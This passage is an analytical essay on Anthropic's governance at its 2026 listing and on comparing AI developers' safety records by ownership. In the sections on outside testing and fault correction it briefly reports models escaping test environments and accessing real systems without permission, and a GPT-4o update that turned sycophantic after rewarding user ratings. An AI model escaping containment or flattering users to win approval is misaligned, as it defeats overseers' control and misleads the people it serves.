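| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Full |

The general vote elects the other three directors and decides most other questions put to shareholders. The founders' 50.1% is a majority, so holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", according to the filing. Lichtenberg points out two limits on the founders' power. If most of them can't agree, their 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. They also lose the 50.1% once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

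The filing justifies the founders' majority by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Their financial stake is much smaller. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned about 2% of the company before the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, which implies that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They would therefore bear about $100 million of a $1 billion loss, or about $20 million after giving away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged.

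As at Meta, a small stake gives more weight to the founders' own motives. For example, they might take risks to beat a rival if they believe the world will be safer with Anthropic in the lead. The trust is meant to be a check on them.

### How much power the trust has

Accounts of how many directors the trust elects differ partly because its power has grown. At first it could elect one of five directors, a number that would rise in stages to three, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). By October 2026 the trust controlled four of the board's seven seats. The final prospectus left that number unchanged.

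The trust can fill four of the seven board seats, but one of them requires additional approval, so it cannot choose a majority on its own. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, reports that one of the four seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break a tie.

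The trust's other powers are harder to establish. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the trust can block important decisions. The filing published four days later says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Anthropic's 2023 description gave the trust a right to advance notice of certain major decisions, which is weaker than a right to block them. In general, then, the trustees influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice, though one company policy gives them a veto in a particular case.

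Shareholders can also overrule the trust. Anthropic called its trust an experiment in 2023 and allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained power. The 2026 filing gives employees a vote only on certain limited matters, which fits Mowshowitz's reading that employees and the founders can now overrule the trust together.

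The founders' 50.1% is therefore probably not enough by itself. If the rules required 85% of the general vote, for example, the founders would also need about 70% of the Class A votes. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* describes an earlier version of the charter, which also required 75% of the board to approve changes to the trust's rights. On a board of seven, that means six directors, including at least three of the four chosen by the trust. If a similar rule still applies, abolishing the trust would require votes from directors it had chosen.

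Outside investors are unlikely to be able to enforce the trust's rules themselves. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that to sue, they must first hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year, then keep them until the case ends. Such a stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars. Amazon and Google each own more than 10% of the company, but probably can't count their Class N shares, which have no votes. The company, the trustees and the founders can all enforce the agreement, but if they all agreed to ignore it, hardly anyone else could challenge them in court.

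### Who would win a dispute over a release?

Suppose Amodei wants to release a new model next week, the trustees want three more months of tests, and shareholders are divided.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the policy, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, decide whether the risk assessment and the plan for release are adequate. The trustees can block a release only if the case for it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report before the release can go ahead.

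This veto covers an important case, because a company in a race will be tempted to argue that its rivals have already made the world dangerous. But Amodei could avoid it by arguing that the model's safeguards are good enough. The veto is also part of a company policy, which is easier to rewrite than a charter.

If the veto doesn't apply, the trustees can ask the board to stop the release. The four directors they elect are a majority and could order Amodei to wait, or dismiss him if he refused. But those directors don't have to do what the trustees ask. They owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and must judge for themselves how to strike the balance that PBC law requires. If one of the trust's seats were empty and the board split three to three, Amodei would win, provided the old rule on ties still applied after the listing.

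The trustees could then replace the directors who had disappointed them. Four of the trust's five positions were filled when Anthropic listed. The trustees would need to agree, find suitable candidates and obtain the extra approval for one seat. Anthropic's first search for trustees took a year. An emergency search for directors could be much faster, but it would probably take longer than the week before the release.

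The divided shareholders would hardly matter, since they don't vote on releases. The founders would win any general vote if most of them agreed. To remove the trust's powers, the founders would also need the employees' support, and organising such a vote would take time.

Amodei would therefore probably prevail in the first week, unless the veto applied or the trust's directors sided with the trustees immediately. Over the following weeks, the trustees could prevail by changing the board, which could then withdraw the model. If the dispute lasted for months, the founders and employees could probably defeat the trustees.

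Employees could also settle the matter sooner by threatening to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Anthropic's employees might take either side. Many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety, but they also own shares whose value could depend on the release.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked Kevin Frazier, director of an AI law programme at the University of Texas, who has the final say over a dangerous model. Frazier had not found an explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus that such decisions must go to the board. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, which is a clearer power than Anthropic's trust has.

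### The trustees and their critics

Frazier described the trust to Stokel-Walker as "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and trustees now choose one another for one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. According to Zinner, they must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to do this work, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

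Like nonprofit managers, the trustees own no shares that would lose value after a scandal. They serve one-year terms, which may also discourage them from causing trouble, although only their fellow trustees decide whether to reappoint them.

Mowshowitz objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The current trustees' backgrounds give his objection some support. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The five trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, who founded an AI alignment research organisation. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

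Trustees don't need to be AI researchers to choose good directors, and the range of expertise among Anthropic's trustees could help with risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. But they may find it hard to challenge managers' technical claims. OpenAI's former directors had a similar problem because they depended on Altman for information. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its two members were the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, both of whom the trust had elected to the board. Committee members must also rely on the company's staff to explain test results.

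Legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who discussed Anthropic's filing in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), warned after OpenAI's crisis in 2023 that unusual governance structures might not withstand pressure to make a profit for long. Danone's experience supports him, but its shareholders could vote out the directors who had backed Faber. Anthropic's public shareholders can't vote out any of the seven directors without the founders or the trust, so that pressure would have to influence the founders, trustees and employees themselves.

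Mowshowitz also thinks the filing downplays both the dangers of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its research, and it won't slow down much unless they do. If that is right, competition limits Anthropic's caution more than its shareholders do, and no class of shares can remove that limit.

Anthropic meant the trust to deal with extreme events, not to supervise ordinary releases. In 2023 it argued that commercial success and public benefit usually go together, because safety research requires advanced models and the money to build them. It expected the trust, for example, to make sure that managers had reason to look for catastrophic risks instead of trying to be first to market. The trust might therefore do its job without ever stopping a release, if the directors it chose hired careful managers,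 and outsiders could have trouble telling it from a trust that did nothing useful.

### The flotation and the cost of waiting

Anthropic's shares opened at about $111 on 19 November, above the offer price of $83, but closed at $88.91 the following day. Besides its public offering, the company sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom. Together, the two sales came to nearly $120 billion, including extra shares sold by the banks that managed the offering. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion of that.

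Anthropic tells investors in the filing that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. Sharma proposes testing that promise by asking whether a company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic must pay about $70.7 billion under its existing contracts in the year from October 2026, or roughly $17 billion every 90 days. The money it raised would easily cover that, and most of its revenue would continue during the delay. The listing has probably made caution easier in this respect, because Anthropic no longer needs to impress private investors before its cash runs out.

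The pressure could return later. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at about $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Together with the new money, that would cover a little over a quarter of the total. The rest must come from future revenue, loans or more share sales, and the price of those shares will depend on what investors expect. The founders would keep their voting power if the company issued more Class A shares, but they would still need investors willing to buy them.

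Some suppliers also have influence that doesn't come from votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. According to Zinner, Google's purchase of shares in November turned $10 billion of its promised financing into cash and left another $10 billion subject to conditions. Like an analyst's forecast, a revenue target attached to funding could tempt managers to launch a model early if they were slightly short of it. But Google couldn't dismiss a director who chose to miss the target, and Zinner found no evidence that any supplier has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic.

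Broadcom has offered to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay for chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash, so it wouldn't make a short release delay harder to afford. But if Anthropic borrowed the full amount, it would owe nearly $3.8 billion more after a year, whether or not it had released a new model.

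## What AI developers under different owners have done

Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's nonprofit are supposed to make those companies more careful than developers with ordinary owners. Outsiders can check this by comparing how long developers test their models, when they publish the results, whom they let test before a release, which models they hold back, and how they respond to faults. But developers differ in much more than ownership. A change in one company's practices after it restructures, raises money or lists its shares is stronger evidence, because its products and most of its leaders stay the same.

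### Two ways to score developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read evidence up to 3 June and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

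The Center for AI Safety, a separate nonprofit, scores the models themselves. Its dashboard averages the scores from six tests, including tests of whether a model obeys an attacker's instructions, lies under pressure, or answers dangerous questions about viruses. The index uses the dashboard as one of its 37 indicators, but mostly covers what companies do and disclose.

The table gives both scores for seven of the nine companies. It leaves out two smaller developers, Z.ai of China and Mistral of France.

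| Developer | Who holds control | Index (higher is better) | Dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust and co-founders | 2.66 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | Nonprofit | 2.28 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's founders | 2.01 | 57.7 |
| Meta | Founder | 1.32 | Not tested |
| Alibaba | Partnership of managers | 0.87 | 56.3 |
| xAI | Founder | 0.65 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | Founder | 0.47 | 60.2 |

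Anthropic and OpenAI come first and second on both measures. But OpenAI's index score is closer to Google DeepMind's than to Anthropic's, although Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all have founders with special voting shares, yet their scores range from 0.65 to 2.01, a spread twice the gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The form of control therefore predicts a developer's score rather poorly, and under founder control a lot seems to depend on who the founder is.

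The index also scores ownership itself, because one indicator rewards legal commitments to put safety ahead of profit, such as public benefit status. A company with such a commitment could score higher even if the commitment didn't change what the company did. The effect is probably small. Without the governance area, the published grades in the other five areas average about 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.1 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Google DeepMind, so the order stays the same, though OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is slim.

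A more serious problem is that the index partly measures openness. The experts relied on what the nine companies publish and on a survey that only five of them answered. Answering the survey also earned a company credit on one indicator. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a secretive company from a careless one.

xAI shows how much the choice of measure matters. It fails the index but comes third on the dashboard, ahead of Google DeepMind. Its model, Grok, did unusually well at avoiding harm in text-based games and almost as badly as DeepSeek's model at resisting attackers. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, which is a reason to look at the individual tests as well as the average. The average also exaggerates the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Nearly all of it comes from the questions about viruses, and without them the two companies score 33.3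 and 33.9.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a third assessment, published in December, of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The assessment also found large differences between models, and open-weight models did worst. Any owner can publish a model's weights or keep them private, so a comparison of owners can easily become a comparison of open and closed models.

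### Who tests the models before release

OpenAI used a wider range of outside testers than Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, the testers for GPT-5.5 included American and British government institutes and several private laboratories. The longest continuous access any of them had was two to three weeks. Google DeepMind reported the same maximum for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic named only Britain's AI Security Institute and did not specify how long it had access. Anthropic therefore had one of the thinner records of outside testing among the leading developers, although its overall score was the best.

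Meta timed its outside testing better than OpenAI did. Outsiders finished testing Meta's Muse Spark model before the company's staff began using it widely, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished only after broad internal use. Early testing matters because a model can do harm inside a company, as OpenAI found when an agent escaped from its testing environment. xAI gave no details of outside tests in its report on Grok 4.1, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have not publicly mentioned outside tests of their models.

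None of the nine companies reported hiring outsiders to check whether its tests for dangerous abilities were accurate and thorough. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, but not of whether those frameworks are strict enough.

Outsiders can rarely tell how long a developer spent on its own tests, but they can see when its safety report appears. The record from 2025 doesn't favour any one kind of owner:

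- OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that writes reports from online sources, on 2 February and published its system card on 25 February.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published a short model card on 16 April. It said that the first release had been experimental. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.
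- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July without a safety report and published one on 20 August.

Google's report was 22 days late and OpenAI's was 23, although a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and no similar body controlled Google. Anthropic published detailed system cards with its main releases that year. xAI was the slowest, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it, though they worked for its rivals.

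California has required release-day reports since January 2026, so publishing one is now a weaker sign of voluntary care. The reports still vary in length and frankness. xAI's report on Grok 4.1 covered biological and cyber risks but not whether the model could automate AI research, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all discussed for their own models.

### Models that developers held back

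Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained in *Core Views on AI Safety*, in March 2023, that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it had begun offering Claude once public models had nearly caught up. Anthropic's trust did not yet exist, so the founders' views better explain the delay. The company had raised $580 million in April 2022, so it could afford to wait.

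Google held back its chatbot LaMDA at about the same time for a different reason. It had demonstrated LaMDA in May 2021 but had not offered it to the public as a rival to search. In December 2022, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had more reputation to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave people false answers. Google, a listed company with ordinary commercial motives, therefore showed much the same restraint as a company founded to make AI safe.

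OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, and Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public a week later. Neither Anthropic nor Google had changed its form of ownership since ChatGPT's release. But once a rival had gone first, waiting no longer prevented a race, and they could lose customers by holding back.

OpenAI has also held models back. In the summer of 2025 it twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, the second time to run more safety tests, before releasing it on 5 August. Altman pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back after publishing them. OpenAI was updating its hosted models frequently during this period, so it seems to have taken more time over a release it couldn't correct later.

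In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write programs that exploited these flaws, in some cases for less than $50. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first, and did not offer it to the general public.

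Anthropic gave up revenue with this decision, since many more customers would have paid for the model. But it also had commercial reasons to be careful. An attack using its model could have ruined its reputation and brought lawsuits shortly before it planned to sell shares. A large model is also expensive to run, so the company might have had trouble serving everyone at once. Anthropic was still private at the time, so the decision can't show what it would do as a listed company.

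Government intervention makes later cases harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request before releasing it publicly on 9 July. Counting restricted releases would therefore overstate how cautious the two companies chose to be, because the government was partly responsible for the restrictions.

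### How quickly developers correct faults

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model overly flattering, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. On 2 May it published an account of what had gone wrong. The update had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably rewarded flattery. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial had liked it.

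This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers who concentrate on what the tests measure. OpenAI had figures for what users liked but no test for flattery, and it gave the figures more weight than the testers' doubts. A company could make this mistake under any owner, and there is no evidence that investors asked for the launch. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop future releases.

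xAI took longer over a more harmful fault. By the end of December 2025, people were using Grok in large numbers to make sexualised images of real people, including children. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on its social network to paying users. It announced a block on edits that undressed real people only the following week, after governments in several countries had threatened or taken action.

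Comparing the responses to OpenAI's flattery and Grok's images isn't quite fair, because the two faults harmed different people. The flattery annoyed OpenAI's own users, who complained, so correcting it was good for business. The people in Grok's images often weren't its users, while many of the users who made the images wanted the feature. The harm was therefore an externality, the kind of harm for which an owner's concern for strangers should matter most. A slow response at one founder-controlled company is consistent with that, but doesn't show how a nonprofit or a trust would have responded to the same fault.

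Anthropic and OpenAI responded almost identically to a more comparable problem. In the summer of 2026, they disclosed within about a week of each other that their models had escaped from test environments and accessed real computer systems without permission. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

### OpenAI's shrinking tests

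OpenAI kept the same form of ownership from 2019 to 2025, with a nonprofit in control and a cap on investors' profits. Reports suggest that the time available for testing before a release nevertheless fell sharply over that period.

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full and spent about six months testing GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023. In July 2024, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week that May. According to people familiar with the matter, staff were invited to a launch party before the tests were finished. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

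In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess new models, down from several months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a model designed to reason through problems step by step. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and was satisfied with the balance between speed and thoroughness.

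These accounts come largely from anonymous people, and shorter testing isn't always worse. By 2025, OpenAI was releasing models every few months, so each differed less from the last than GPT-4 had from GPT-3.5, and some tests could carry over from one model to the next. Automated tests may also find in a day what would have taken people weeks, but they are less likely than people to discover a danger that nobody thought to test for.

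Neither nonprofit control nor the profit cap prevented the reduction, whatever its exact size. Competition is one possible cause, because OpenAI had few serious rivals when it tested GPT-4 and several by the time it tested o3. Investor pressure is another, because the company had raised tens of billions of dollars and needed much more. Both grew at the same time, so one company's record isn't enough to separate their effects.

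The October 2025 restructuring hasn't obviously changed OpenAI's record. Its grade in the index fell by at most one step, from C+ to C, between December 2025 and July 2026, and the company still ranked behind Anthropic and ahead of Google DeepMind.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI changed its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. A new clause allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and make sure it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

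The clause has some justification, because keeping a model that helps people build weapons off the market may protect nobody if a rival has already released a similar one. But the clause also makes one company's safeguards depend partly on those of its least careful competitor. If every developer adopts such a clause, one careless release can allow all of them to weaken their rules.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The commitment had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since the first version in 2023, and version 3.0 removed it. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't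 help anyone for the company to stop while competitors carried on.

Anthropic also added duties, including regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of those reports. The index's reviewers still considered its framework the most detailed of the nine. But one reviewer thought the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute recommended reversing it.

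The timing of both changes is weak evidence that investors influenced them. OpenAI revised its policy 15 days after announcing a $40 billion funding round, and Anthropic made its change 12 days after announcing a $30 billion round. But a company that raises money twice a year spends about a third of its time within a month of a funding round, so policy changes made on random dates would often fall near one.

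Google DeepMind and Meta did not restructure or have to raise money from venture investors, and the founders who controlled each company kept control. But the index's reviewers found that both had also weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have built a durable replacement. Four developers with very different owners made similar changes, so competition explains this better than anything particular to the owners.

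Anthropic's case also suggests that giving a trust more power doesn't guarantee stricter promises. The trust gained three board seats between 2023 and 2026, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause during the same period. The earlier policy required the board to consult the trust before changing the policy. The trustees may have agreed with the change, or disagreed and lacked the votes to prevent it.

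In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic argues that Anthropic's leaders have broken or quietly abandoned several safety commitments, and that its governance is unlikely to hold up under real pressure. He thinks potential employees should treat Anthropic more like a normal company. The revised policy supports his claim about the commitments. His advice to employees is harder to judge, because Anthropic still does better than most normal AI companies on the available measures.

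### Changes at xAI and Meta

xAI gave up a mission structure without most people noticing. It became a Nevada benefit corporation, a form similar to a PBC, in April 2023 and dropped that status in May 2024. Its lawyers were still describing it in court as a benefit corporation a year later. The status had evidently made so little visible difference that outsiders could not tell it had gone.

xAI came fourth of eight companies in the December 2025 edition of the index, according to Fortune (2025). SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and by July it had fallen to seventh of nine. The scandal over Grok's images lowered its score, and for the first time it didn't answer the institute's survey. SpaceX was preparing to list its shares, so its lawyers may have discouraged staff from answering voluntary questions. Musk was in charge before and after the purchase, so a new controlling owner can't explain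 the decline.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the index over the same period. It published a fuller safety framework and used more outside testers. It also kept the weights of Muse Spark private, after years of publishing those of its main models. Zuckerberg had enough votes to make all these decisions throughout this period. The index's reviewers noticed a change of attitude after Meta replaced some of its leaders, which fits the finding that medical device companies with different executives had different recall records.

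### A researcher who had worked at both

Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI, a nonprofit-controlled company, and then at Anthropic, which has a trust. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, writing that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work real but inadequate for the pressure they were under. He argued that researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such powerful systems. On that view, a better trust or nonprofit board would not be enough, because the decision would still belong to the company.

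Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about the future. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

He had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he knew it less well than OpenAI. He kept some OpenAI shares but left Anthropic two months before his shares there would have vested, so he had no financial reason to prefer Anthropic, which makes his comparison more credible. But he trained models rather than deciding when to release them, and one person's experience at two companies can't show that ownership caused the difference.

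Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, publicly agreed with much of the criticism. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public. An employee of a listed company might hesitate to write this, since it could affect the share price.

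Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace across the industry. The delays promised in November went further than anything in Anthropic's policy that February. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Huamani also reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. A company developing twice as fast could add several weeks of delay and still release models more quickly than before.

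### What seven developers can prove

Two of the seven developers in the table, Anthropic and OpenAI, have structures meant to put a mission ahead of profit, and they rank first and second. This could happen by chance. If ownership had no effect and every order were equally likely, they would take the top two places 1 time in 21 (4.8%), because seven companies form 21 possible pairs. With all nine companies in the index, the chance would be 1 in 36.

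Researchers often take a result seriously if it had less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, but that standard assumes they chose the test before seeing the results. Here, there are many rankings to choose from. Stanford University's HELM Safety test, which checks whether models refuse harmful requests, ranks Alibaba first with 0.98, ahead of OpenAI with 0.97 and Anthropic with 0.96. Even if ownership made no difference, someone who tried four unrelated rankings of seven companies would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one with Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two places.

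Repeating the index doesn't help much either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the same three places in December 2025, but the newer edition kept 35 of the earlier indicators and most of the experts. A second measurement makes it less likely that the order is an error, but it doesn't add any companies to the comparison.

Even if the order isn't due to chance, the founders' beliefs might explain it rather than ownership. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company more focused on safety, and they designed its structure to match. They might have run an ordinary company just as carefully. DeepMind's founders also worried about the dangers of AI long before Google bought it in 2014, which could help explain why it comes third without a mission structure. But such beliefs aren't enough, because Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and his company xAI fails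 the index.

The developers also have different customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may refuse to buy a model that leaks their data or behaves unpredictably. xAI built Grok into a social network and advertised it as less restricted than its rivals. The three leading companies also have more money and larger safety teams than most of the others, so they can run more tests and write longer reports. American and Chinese developers face different laws and different expectations about what to publish.

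Seven companies are too few to adjust statistically for all these differences. Dividing them into just two groups by each of founders' beliefs, main customers, country and whether the weights are public would create 16 combinations, more than twice the number of companies. Most companies would have no other company to be compared with. The studies of coal mines and recalls could make such adjustments because they had thousands of observations.

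The listings of SpaceX in June and Anthropic in November 2026 will allow a somewhat better test. Researchers could compare each company's scores before and after its listing with those of Google DeepMind and Meta, whose ownership stayed the same. If Anthropic's score fell by 0.3 while the scores of those two fell by 0.2, most of Anthropic's decline would probably have causes that affect the whole industry. Evidence collection for the July index ended nine days before SpaceX listed, so the index can serve as the baseline for both companies. But two listings are a very small sample, and Anthropic's co-founders and trust kept control of its board after the listing.
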